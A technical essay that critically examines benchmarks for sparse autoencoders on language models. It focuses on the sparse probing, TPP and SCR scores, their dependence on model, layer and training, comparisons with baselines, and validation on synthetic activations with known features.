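A dictionary that splits a concept across many latents can still score well if N, the number of latents used, is large, but not if N is small. The right N therefore also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to understand a concept by reading its latents needs it concentrated in a few of them, while someone who wants to remove a concept automatically may not mind deleting 100.

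Very small and very large values of N both cause problems. At N = 2, the two Gemma Scope dictionaries have TPP scores of 0.009 and 0.005, which leaves little room to distinguish dictionaries. At N = 500, designs no longer rank consistently in SAEBench, and Chanin found that scores get worse as training continues. The 16k dictionary activates a quarter as many latents on an average token. Its SCR score peaks at N = 50 and falls from 0.410 to 0.302 by N = 500, presumably because the deletions start to remove the concept the classifier is supposed to keep.

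In their original TPP paper, Karvonen and colleagues raised N until the scores of different SAEs diverged. This ensures that the test separates SAEs, but not that it ranks the better ones higher. SAEBench already computes scores for a range of N, so researchers can publish all of them without extra computation, and readers can see whether a result depends on one value of N.

### Model and layer

Even with the same width, L0 and N, results from one language model may not hold for another. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their SAEBench experiments on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B. The trends in reconstruction were similar, but those in SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption differed substantially. For example, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared.

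They attribute this to the smaller model's weaker grasp of concepts such as professions. Their TPP paper supports this explanation, as they left the Amazon reviews out of the evaluation of the even smaller Pythia-70M because its probes were so poor at recognising product categories. The dictionary's size relative to the model's width may also matter. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 entries, so a 65k dictionary has about 85 latents per dimension, three times as many as on Gemma-2-2B. Whatever the cause, researchers who compare designs on a small model to save computing time may get a different ranking than they would on a larger one. *Aligned Training* gives another example of this, since the new method is better at every L0 on Pythia-160M.

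Chanin's scores for public dictionaries on three models show how far the two tests can disagree:

| Score | Gemma-2-2B, 16k | GPT-2 small, 32k | Llama-3.1-8B, 32k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.756 | 0.700 | 0.782 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.690 | 0.742 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.400 | 0.337 | 0.127 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.287 | 0.128 | 0.121 |

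The Llama dictionary has the highest score on the original version of sparse probing and the lowest on TPP. Its TPP score with 500 latents deleted is lower than the Gemma dictionary's score with 50 deleted (0.138). This fits the earlier finding that larger models need a larger N. But the dictionaries also differ in design, width and training, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the language model.

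Scores also vary between layers of the same model. Sparse probing scores for Gemma Scope dictionaries are higher in later layers. In the December post, Karvonen and colleagues report that wider dictionaries were strictly worse at sparse probing in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, while the results in layer 19 were mixed. The best L0 for sparse probing also differed between layers. They suggest that later layers contain more abstract features, which may change how many latents a dictionary needs for a given concept. The dictionaries they trained for the published version of SAEBench cover only one layer of each model, so the effects of width and L0 could be different in other layers.

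## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on these tests?

SAEs beat single entries of the activation vector at sparse probing, and they beat dictionaries with random parts by a smaller margin. They usually do worse than an ordinary probe trained on the whole activation. Most of this evidence concerns sparse probing, because neither of the two largest comparisons below includes TPP.

### Channels, neurons and principal components

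The simplest baseline uses no dictionary. It treats each of the 2,304 entries of a Gemma-2-2B activation, called channels, as a latent, so at k = 1 the probe uses a single channel. Karvonen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.65 for this baseline at layer 12, and all of their SAEs did significantly better. The 16k Gemma Scope dictionary for the same layer scores 0.756.

Beating single channels is a low bar, because they are an essentially arbitrary set of axes. Even so, a single channel achieves almost 60 percent of the 16k dictionary's improvement over guessing, which scores about 0.50.

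Neurons should be a stronger baseline, but Karvonen and colleagues compared them with SAEs only on automated interpretability, which scores how well a language model can describe what a latent responds to, and SAEs did much better. The closest evidence on deletion is the SHIFT experiment, where removing 55 latents corrected the biased classifier about twice as well as removing 55 neurons.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is harder to compare with an SAE, because researchers usually compare SAEs at equal L0 and PCA's L0 is above the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues fitted PCA to 200 million activations and treated every component as a latent, which gives a dictionary with an L0 of about 2,304.

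Principal components are dense, so each one is above or below its average on every text, whether or not the text has anything to do with dentists. Setting a component to zero therefore moves every text to the average along that axis, while zeroing an SAE latent changes only the tokens on which the latent fired.

In sparse probing, PCA may be at a disadvantage because the selection rule favors latents with large values. The first few components vary far more than the rest, so they will tend to be selected even when a component that varies less separates the classes better. Karvonen and colleagues found that the SAEs' lead over PCA grows substantially from k = 1 to k = 5, and suggest that SAEs may be especially good at concepts that need several latents. The selection rule could also explain some of that growth. A fairer test would keep only the largest components on each token, for example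 the top 80. PCA would then have the L0 of a typical SAE, but its reconstruction would no longer be perfect.

### SAEs for an untrained language model

Another baseline is an SAE trained on a language model that has not itself been trained. In the Pythia-1B experiment mentioned earlier, Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of both the trained model and its untrained version. If a test measures how well an SAE finds what the language model has learned, the SAEs for the untrained version should score poorly.

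On sparse probing and SCR they did, scoring about as well as single channels, or worse. On TPP, however, they had the higher scores.

Karvonen and colleagues reply that the two sets of TPP scores are not comparable because the probes start from different accuracies. On the sparse probing tasks, ordinary probes reached 94 percent accuracy on the trained model and 84 percent on the untrained one.

TPP could be higher on the untrained model even if its SAE separates concepts no better, because its probes start out less accurate. A probe at 84 percent accuracy can lose only 34 points before it is guessing, compared with 44 for a probe at 94 percent, but it also has more texts close to its cutoff, so the same disturbance changes more of its answers. Suppose half the texts are positive, the probe's totals are bell-shaped within each class, and a deletion lowers the totals of the positive texts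 by half a standard deviation. The 94 percent probe then loses 4.3 points and the 84 percent probe loses 7.5.

The reply is therefore reasonable, but the concern remains. An untrained model still gives different words different activations, and the 84 percent shows how well such cues work on these tasks. An SAE could learn latents for words such as "dental", and deleting them would mainly hurt the dentist probe. A good TPP score may then reflect how well the SAE separates vocabulary rather than what the model has learned about professions. Researchers could test this by measuring how many standard deviations each deletion moves the probes' totals, which would make the two models easier to compare.

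### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens for each, and compared them with three baselines:

- Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
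- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- Frozen Encoder: the encoder directions stay at random values, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

They conclude that these baselines match fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, while the trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

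| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

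No single baseline matches the trained SAE on both tests. The Frozen Decoder scores 0.69 on sparse probing but only 0.554 on RAVEL, where leaving the model unchanged would give about 0.5. The Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.73 on RAVEL but is six points behind on sparse probing.

The Frozen Decoder is also a weak control for sparse probing, because the test uses only the encoder, which was trained. Korznikov and colleagues also drew its decoder directions to match the covariance of real activations, so even those were not completely arbitrary. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, the score at k = 1 was 0.669.

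The Frozen Encoder is the better control. It scores 0.638, slightly below the 0.65 for single channels. At k = 5 it achieves about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing, almost the same share as Chanin's random dictionary of equal L0.

The significance tests show the same difference between the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons at k = 1, covering three layers, two SAE designs and five versions of the baselines, and the trained SAE was significantly better in 21. It was significantly better in 11 of the 12 comparisons with a frozen encoder, but in only 10 of the 18 with a restricted decoder. One of those 10 was against a baseline that explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500. The other nine comparisons don't show that the methods are equal, because a test with three seeds and a spread of about 0.03 can easily miss a gap of a few points.

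The gaps are larger in deeper layers. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 at k = 1, compared with 0.758 for the best baseline. At k = 5, the SAE scored 0.900 and the best baseline 0.829.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than its name suggests. If $r$ is a latent's random starting direction and $f$ is a feature at right angles to it, training can move the latent to

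$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The best match among 73,728 purely random directions would be only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such a decoder is very unlikely to align with any given feature, but their calculation concerns a similarity of 0.8 or more, and a latent could be useful with much less.

They also tightened the constraint to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31. Sparse probing at k = 1 fell from 0.659 to 0.637, and RAVEL fell from 0.728 to 0.681. The RAVEL result means that decoder directions very close to random ones can edit facts almost as well as learned ones. On the two other layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL. The baselines come close to those scores, but this is weak evidence that they match trained SAEs, because neither does much better than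 an edit that changes nothing.

A sparse probing score of 0.69 is poor evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features, but a clear lead over a frozen encoder is better evidence. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and reporting the gap between them and the SAE on each test. They did not test a frozen decoder on TPP, where it would be especially informative because TPP uses decoder directions both to choose latents and to delete them. Chanin's damaged dictionaries scored almost zero on TPP, but neither had an encoder trained to work with its decoder, which might have improved the score.

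### Ordinary probes

A stronger baseline uses the labels to find its own direction in the activations, instead of choosing among directions an SAE has already learned. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest such comparison, on the 113 tasks that later became sae-probes. They asked whether adding SAE probes would improve results for someone who already trains other probes.

The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. These SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The existing toolkit had five methods that used the raw activation: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

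With plenty of clean data, they expected SAE probes to lose, because an SAE discards some of the information in an activation. They hoped for an advantage when the data were poor. Someone with ten labelled biographies might do better to choose among ready-made concepts than to fit a weight to each of the 3,584 entries of a Gemma-2-9B activation. They therefore tested four difficult conditions:

- Scarce data, with as few as 2 and as many as 1,024 labelled examples.
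- Class imbalance, with positives making up 5 to 95 percent of the examples.
- Label noise, with up to half of the labels flipped.
- Shifted inputs, with test texts that differ from the training texts, for example because they are in another language.

For each dataset, the researchers picked the ordinary method with the best AUC on validation texts held back from training, and recorded its AUC on separate test texts. They then added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure, using the change in test AUC to measure what the SAE probes contribute.

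This procedure chooses the method with the highest validation AUC and reports that method's test AUC, so adding SAEs to the toolkit can lower the result. Suppose logistic regression has an AUC of 0.93 on the validation texts and 0.91 on the test texts, while an SAE probe has 0.94 and 0.90. The procedure would pick the SAE probe, and the result would fall from 0.91 to 0.90.

The result depended on how the methods were compared. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, lead authors Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels recall that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets when they compared each method's best test score. Once they had to choose a method from its validation score, they could not reliably tell which would do better, and they concluded that the wins were probably due to chance. They had originally subtitled an earlier post on the project "Absolutely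 something!", and later added a note that the results were now "substantially more negative".

SAE probes gave no consistent improvement in any of the four conditions. With plentiful, balanced data, they beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2 percent of the datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar results on Llama-3.1-8B, although they did not repeat the test with shifted inputs on that model.

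The procedure doesn't seem to explain the SAE probes' poor results. Adding many SAE probes makes it more likely that one is picked because it happens to fit the validation texts, which could count against SAEs. But SAE probes also lost when the researchers compared them directly with the ordinary methods. With very few examples, the procedure even favoured SAEs, because several methods often had perfect validation scores and the researchers chose the SAE probe when there was a tie.

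A high sparse probing score can mislead, as one of the shifted datasets shows. The best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, so it would score almost perfectly for the concept on an English-only benchmark. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64. They found that it fires much more on the English phrase than on translations into other languages, and not at all on the French one.

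### Where SAEs seemed to help

The most promising results came from looking at what individual latents respond to. One task used CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the label on about a quarter of them. On those sentences, a classifier using only this latent did better than logistic regression on the activations.

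But the sentences that logistic regression most confidently marked as wrong also revealed the bad labels, so the SAE wasn't needed to find them. Kantamneni and Engels still think SAEs made this considerably easier, because public tools already show the texts on which each latent fires. They add that an ordinary probe might not reveal a cue that is only the second or third most important, while an SAE might give that cue its own latent.

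SAE probes also appeared to gain an advantage from using whole texts. The main experiments used only the last token. On a sample of 60 datasets, letting SAE probes use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised their win rate from 2.2 to 19.6 percent, but the competing probes still used only one token. Adding an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to lowered the win rate to 8.7 percent. SAEBench also pools its latents over the whole text, so a fair comparison between its scores and those of an ordinary probe requires giving that probe the whole text too.

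Newer SAE designs did not close the gap with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Probing performance rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reconstruction at a given sparsity clearly improved over the same period.

Studies of other tasks have also favoured simpler methods. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported in *AxBench* that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering language models. That year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and announced they were giving SAE research a lower priority. However, Kantamneni and colleagues write that SAEs seemed to be the best available method at the time for interpreting the models that score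 a language model's answers during training, and for preventing unwanted behaviour in a model's output.

### Why a good dictionary can lose to a plain probe

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. With enough labels, an ordinary probe can combine all of that information in whatever way suits the task. A sparse probe can use only k directions, which the SAE learned without reference to the task.

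Even an ideal SAE could therefore lose to an ordinary probe. Suppose the concept is "works in health care", and the model represents it as 40 equally common professions, each with its own direction. An ideal SAE would have one latent for each profession. If half the texts are positive, a probe that reads 16 of these latents detects 16 of the 40 professions and is right 70 percent of the time. An ordinary probe can combine all 40 directions in a single set of weights and may be right almost every time. A worse SAE that had found only ten of the professions would score about 62 percent, so the ideal SAE would beat it but still lose to the ordinary probe.

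A reader of *Takeaways* made a similar point in the comments and gave two more reasons why an ideal SAE might lose. Every task in the study used layer 20, but the model might represent the concept clearly at a different layer. Or it might not represent the concept as a direction at any layer, which seems possible for a task such as deciding whether one half of a text logically follows from the other. In both cases, an ordinary probe can still combine weak cues.

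Someone replying in the same discussion accepts that using one layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but doubts that it makes much difference. The reader's proposed test would settle this by choosing from several layers for each method, based on results on the validation texts.

On TPP, a supervised method would probably beat sparse autoencoders by a wide margin. It could, for example, delete the part of each activation that lies along the dentist probe's weights. The probe would then give every text the same output, so its accuracy on a balanced test would fall to 50 percent. If the probes started at 95 percent, the targeted loss would be 0.45. The TPP score would exceed the 16k Gemma Scope dictionary's 0.069 at N = 20 unless the other probes lost more than 38 points on average. This baseline is unfair because it removes exactly the direction that the test measures. A fairer version would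 learn the direction from one set of texts and test the deletion on probes trained on another.

Someone who has labels for a concept and only wants to detect it should therefore start with an ordinary probe. SAEs may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label, which many researchers consider their main purpose. The reply to the reader's comment accepts this, but adds that a dictionary is much less useful for practical tasks if it captures the model's categories instead of ours. Sparse probing and TPP can't measure how well an SAE finds unlabelled concepts, because both tests start from labelled ones.

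## Do higher scores mean a better dictionary?

Since a language model's true features are unknown, researchers can check only indirectly whether a higher score means a better dictionary. One check is whether the score rises as a dictionary trains, since a half-trained dictionary is presumably worse than a finished one. The other uses artificial activations built from features the researchers chose, where the dictionaries that recover those features best should score highest. Sparse probing does fairly well on both checks. TPP passes each check at some values of N, but the published results show no value at which it passes both.

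### Scores during training

Karvonen and colleagues introduced TPP in 2024. As a sanity check, they trained six TopK and six basic ReLU dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B for 200 million tokens and scored each one at five checkpoints, the first before any training. On average, TPP rose throughout, but most of the gain came early. TopK dictionaries reached 80 percent of their final score after 20 million tokens, and ReLU dictionaries after about 62 million.

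Those scores used the language-model judge. Without it, the untrained ReLU dictionary with about 9,000 active latents did relatively well. A TopK dictionary can't start out that dense because its number of active latents is fixed from the first step. A ReLU dictionary becomes far sparser as it trains, so its curve mixes the effects of learning and of having fewer active latents.

Chanin avoided this problem by training only dictionaries with a fixed L0. The four dictionaries each had 32,768 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens. One BatchTopK and one Matryoshka dictionary had an L0 of 50, and another pair had an L0 of 100. Chanin saved 28 checkpoints per dictionary and fitted a straight line to the scores after the first 100 million tokens. The slopes below give the change in TPP per billion tokens.

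| N | BatchTopK, L0 50 | BatchTopK, L0 100 | Matryoshka, L0 50 | Matryoshka, L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.039 | +0.016 | +0.037 | +0.019 |
| 5 | +0.057 | +0.048 | +0.025 | +0.054 |
| 10 | +0.010 | +0.028 | +0.025 | +0.039 |
| 20 | −0.017 | +0.014 | +0.002 | +0.007 |
| 50 | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.021 | −0.021 |
| 100 | −0.046 | −0.056 | −0.028 | −0.029 |
| 500 | −0.030 | −0.062 | −0.026 | −0.046 |

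TPP rose for all four dictionaries when N was 10 or less and fell for all four when N was 50 or more. Over the 1.4 billion tokens that the lines cover, a slope of −0.048 per billion tokens is a total fall of about 0.07, half the 16k Gemma Scope dictionary's score at N = 50. A second set of Matryoshka dictionaries, which Chanin trained on 300 million tokens, showed the same reversal.

SCR did worse. It fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries even at N = 10, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, and for all four dictionaries at N = 50 and above. Over the same period, reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing and the final RAVEL score improved for every dictionary.

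### Why the training results differ

The 2024 paper and the 2026 audit seem to contradict each other, but they mostly looked at different parts of training.

| | TPP paper (2024) | Audit (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 |
| Designs | TopK and ReLU | BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| Latents | About 18,000 | 32,768 |
| Part of training | 0 to 200 million tokens | 100 million to 1.5 billion tokens |
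| Latents deleted | Up to 50 | 2 to 500 |
| Language-model judge | Yes, in the main results | No |

Both studies would be right if a score climbed steeply for 60 million tokens and then fell slowly over the next billion. The SAEBench paper is consistent with this. Karvonen and colleagues scored TopK and ReLU dictionaries at checkpoints up to 500 million tokens and found that many of the suite's measures got most of the way to their final values by 50 million, then improved slowly. Their main results use N = 20, where Chanin's slopes are nearly flat.

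The judge may also have contributed. It discards latents that look unrelated to the concept, so a run at N = 50 in the 2024 paper could have deleted far fewer than 50 latents. With fewer deletions, Chanin's slopes are also flat or positive.

The slopes indicate that more training after the first 100 million tokens lowers the TPP score when N is large, which is awkward for TPP. Chanin goes further, writing that the decline at N = 500 implies "an untrained SAE is better than a trained SAE". The slopes don't support that, because the fits exclude the untrained checkpoint and the first 100 million tokens of training.

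A falling score could reflect a worse dictionary rather than a faulty test. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and we saw earlier that these can favour absorption, so a dictionary could get worse at separating concepts even as its loss improves. But absorption should mostly hurt TPP at small N, where the deletion misses the narrow latents that now represent part of the concept, and Chanin found the opposite pattern.

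I think saturation is a more likely explanation, since a probe already at chance can't lose more accuracy. If training concentrates "dentist" in fewer latents, ten deletions lower the dentist probe's accuracy more and the score rises. With 500 deletions, the dentist probe may already be close to chance, and most of the remaining deletions can only lower the accuracy of the other probes. For example, the targeted loss might grow from 0.40 to 0.46 while the untargeted loss grows from 0.05 to 0.15, so TPP falls from 0.35 to 0.31. In that case the dictionary has improved, and N is too large for it. Plotting the two losses separately at each checkpoint would show whether this is right.

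### A model with known features

Training curves can't show which dictionary is best unless we assume that more training makes a dictionary better. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) replaced the language model with a program that generates activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature has its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, so the directions have to overlap. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in the activations of a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

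The program builds each activation in four steps:

1. Choose which features are present. The most common ones appear up to 40 percent of the time and the rarest 0.05 percent, with some tendency for certain features to occur together. On average 34 are present at once.
2. Apply a hierarchy. The program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, in which every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never appear together, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
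3. Draw a strength for each feature that is present, typically between 4 and 5.
4. Add everything up:

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, w_i + b$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength (zero if it is absent) and $b$ is a constant offset. The SAE trains only on $x$, without access to the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. At best, such a dictionary would plausibly learn the 4,096 most common features.

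With the truth available, they can measure quality in two ways. The first is the match of directions, which they call the mean correlation coefficient. It pairs each latent with a different feature so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, then takes the average:

$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{j} \left|\, d_j \cdot w_{m(j)} \right|$$

where $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$ and $m(j)$ is the feature paired with it. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and random directions would score about 0.15. The measure is lenient about hedging. A latent that points along its own feature plus 0.3 units of an unrelated one still has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{1.09} \approx 0.96$. It also ignores the encoder completely, so shuffling the decoder directions among the latents would leave the match unchanged.

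The other measure is accuracy of firing, which is the average F1 score across latents when each is treated as a detector for the feature it resembles most. As L0 rises from 15 to 45, the match stays level or improves slightly, while accuracy of firing falls for most designs because latents increasingly fire when their feature is absent. The two measures can therefore rank dictionaries differently, so even in this artificial world there isn't a single correct ranking.

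None of the designs was close to perfect. Matryoshka dictionaries fired most accurately, with an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both quality measures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved and its quality fell, which suggests that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

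### How the scores compare with the truth

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on this data, using five designs (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at seven values of L0. The synthetic tests copy the structure of the real ones:

- Sparse probing has 92 tasks. Some ask about a single feature, such as whether feature 1,347 is present, and others about a combination, such as whether features 17 and 1,098 are both present.
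- TPP has 60 groups of four features that share a parent. These siblings take the place of the professions.
- SCR has between 9 and 12 pairs of features from different trees. One feature in each pair plays the role of profession and the other plays the role of gender.

Chanin then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each score's ranking of the dictionaries with the true ranking. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The results below are for tasks that use only the 4,096 most common features.

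| Score | Setting | Correlation with match of directions | Correlation with accuracy of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | k = 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | k = 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | k = 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | N = 100 | 0.46 | −0.57 |
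| TPP | N = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | N = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either measure, and sparse probing does. Its correlation of 0.49 for single features at k = 16 is probably low because accuracy is near its maximum. Nearly every trained dictionary has an accuracy above 0.99 on those tasks, so accuracy barely separates them, even though their match of directions ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. This is less of a concern on real text at k = 1, where accuracies are mostly between 0.70 and 0.80.

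Sparse probing uses only the encoder, yet it agrees best with a measure that uses only the decoder. Chanin attributes this to the probe learning its own threshold, which lets it ignore a latent's weak firings on the wrong examples. The decoder measure, which compares directions, also doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often.

TPP's correlation with the match is about zero at N = 10, which Chanin treats as standard, and rises to 0.60 at N = 500. The training results showed the opposite pattern, in which TPP looked sound at small N but not at large N. TPP's correlation was also higher on the half of the sibling groups that use features beyond the most common 4,096, at 0.42 for N = 10 and 0.71 for N = 500. The dictionaries presumably have no dedicated latents for those features, so TPP should not have tracked quality on these groups at all. Chanin suspects that TPP responds to some kind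 of mixing between features that the dictionary represents and features that it doesn't.

At N = 10, SCR does fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65. But Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, whose directions are exactly those of the 4,096 most common features and whose encoder returns their exact strengths. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. A likely reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one deletion to remove the cue, so the other nine are useless or harmful, while a dictionary that spreads the cue over many latents may benefit from all ten. With 500 deletions, the same problem would affect every good dictionary, which could explain the correlation of −0.64.

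SCR also depends on how researchers train the probe. With the perfect dictionary and three deliberately damaged ones included, SCR's correlation at N = 10 is 0.79 when each training batch holds 16 texts' worth of examples, as in SAEBench, and 0.54 when it holds 64.

### The influence of L0

The 35 dictionaries are five designs at seven L0 values each, and both quality measures change with L0, so the dictionaries are not 35 independent tests of whether a score tracks quality. A score that depended only on L0, and rose with it, would tend to correlate positively with the match of directions and negatively with firing accuracy.

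TPP has this pattern at N = 100 and N = 500. As we saw earlier, it also gives higher scores at high L0 on real language models. Its correlation of 0.60 may therefore reflect L0 more than how well each dictionary separates features. Sparse probing on single features at k = 16 has a milder form of the pattern. Sparse probing on combinations gives more convincing results, because it correlates positively with both measures. Computing the correlations separately at each L0 would remove the ambiguity.

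Even if a score had no relation to quality, its correlation over 35 dictionaries would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{34} = 0.17$. TPP's −0.03 at N = 10 is well within one standard deviation of zero. The TPP figures for larger N appear to use a subset of 15 dictionaries, which raises the standard deviation to 0.27. The correlation of 0.60 is therefore probably not due to chance, but it is quite imprecise.

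### Three more synthetic models

Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the synthetic model. The correlation between TPP at N = 10 and how well the dictionary's directions match the true ones was roughly zero on the original model. It is 0.65 when features appear half as often, 0.77 when they appear 1.5 times as often, and 0.75 when their strengths vary more. Taken at face value, these results would support using TPP to judge dictionaries.

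However, the new correlations include dictionaries that the −0.03 left out. Each variant has only nine: five trained, three deliberately damaged and one perfect. Telling broken dictionaries from working ones is much easier than ranking the working ones, and here the easy comparisons dominate. Spearman's correlation for $n$ dictionaries without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum \delta^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

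where $\delta$ is the difference between a dictionary's two ranks. Imagine a score that always puts the perfect dictionary first and the damaged ones last, as the quality measure would if it recognised all the damage, but orders the dictionaries within each group at random. For $m$ dictionaries in random order, the squared differences add up to $m(m^2-1)/6$ on average. That is 20 for the five trained dictionaries and 4 for the three damaged ones, so the average correlation is

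$$1 - \frac{6 \times 24}{9 \times 80} = 0.80$$

even though the score can't rank the trained dictionaries at all. The same calculation with 35 trained dictionaries gives 0.28. When Chanin includes the four extra dictionaries on the original model, TPP's correlation is 0.18. The apparent improvement from 0.18 to about 0.7 could therefore come entirely from having fewer trained dictionaries in the mix. (The exact benchmark is lower than 0.80, because one of the damaged dictionaries has a shuffled decoder, and the match of directions doesn't notice shuffling.)

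For the same reason, I wouldn't give much weight to the evidence against SCR from these variants. Its correlation over the five trained dictionaries ranges from 0.90 to −0.10 across the variants, which Chanin considers too much to be sampling noise. But a correlation over five dictionaries has a standard deviation of 0.5 by chance alone, and each variant has only one random seed for its tasks. The correlation for single-feature sparse probing, the most trustworthy score on the original model, ranges from 0.00 to 1.00 across the same variants. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to quality rising and then falling with L0 on that variant, and the same explanation might apply to SCR.

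The variants did weaken one result in favour of sparse probing. On the original model, sparse probing scores for single features outside the 4,096 most common correlate only weakly with quality, at 0.23 once the extra dictionaries are included. A weak correlation is desirable here because the dictionaries aren't supposed to represent those features. On two of the variants, however, the correlation is about 0.7. Chanin suggests that when rare features appear often enough, a probe can detect them through other latents that tend to fire at the same time. A dictionary may then get a good sparse probing score for a concept it has no latent for.

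### Is the synthetic model realistic enough?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs assume that features are directions, and the benchmark's data is built to satisfy that assumption, so a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. They acknowledge that real features may not all be directions, that their hierarchy and correlations are simplified, and that nobody knows the right values for settings such as the number of features.

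The argument also applies to the tests, but less strongly. We can reasonably distrust a score that can't rank dictionaries even when the answer is known, but the failure could come from how Chanin translated the test. Sibling features are a stricter version of professions because they share a parent, while "dentist" and "attorney" may not share one in the model. Each synthetic example is also a single activation, whereas with a text one averages the latents over many tokens.

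The audit's case against SCR and TPP, which relies on synthetic data, is also mildly circular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trust that data partly because Matryoshka dictionaries do well on it, as they do on SAEBench, but some of their SAEBench advantage comes from SCR and TPP. The problem is limited because Matryoshka dictionaries also lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

### The advice to drop TPP and SCR

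Chanin concludes from the audit that researchers should not use TPP or SCR to evaluate SAEs, and recommends reporting reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and the final RAVEL score instead. Part of the reason is that scores vary between repeated runs, and the highest-scoring of several similar dictionaries can change with the training seed.

The advice is well founded for SCR at N = 50 and above, where the score falls during training for all four dictionaries and correlates negatively with both quality measures. At N = 10 the evidence is mixed. The score correlates well with quality on the main synthetic model, but it falls during training for two of the four dictionaries.

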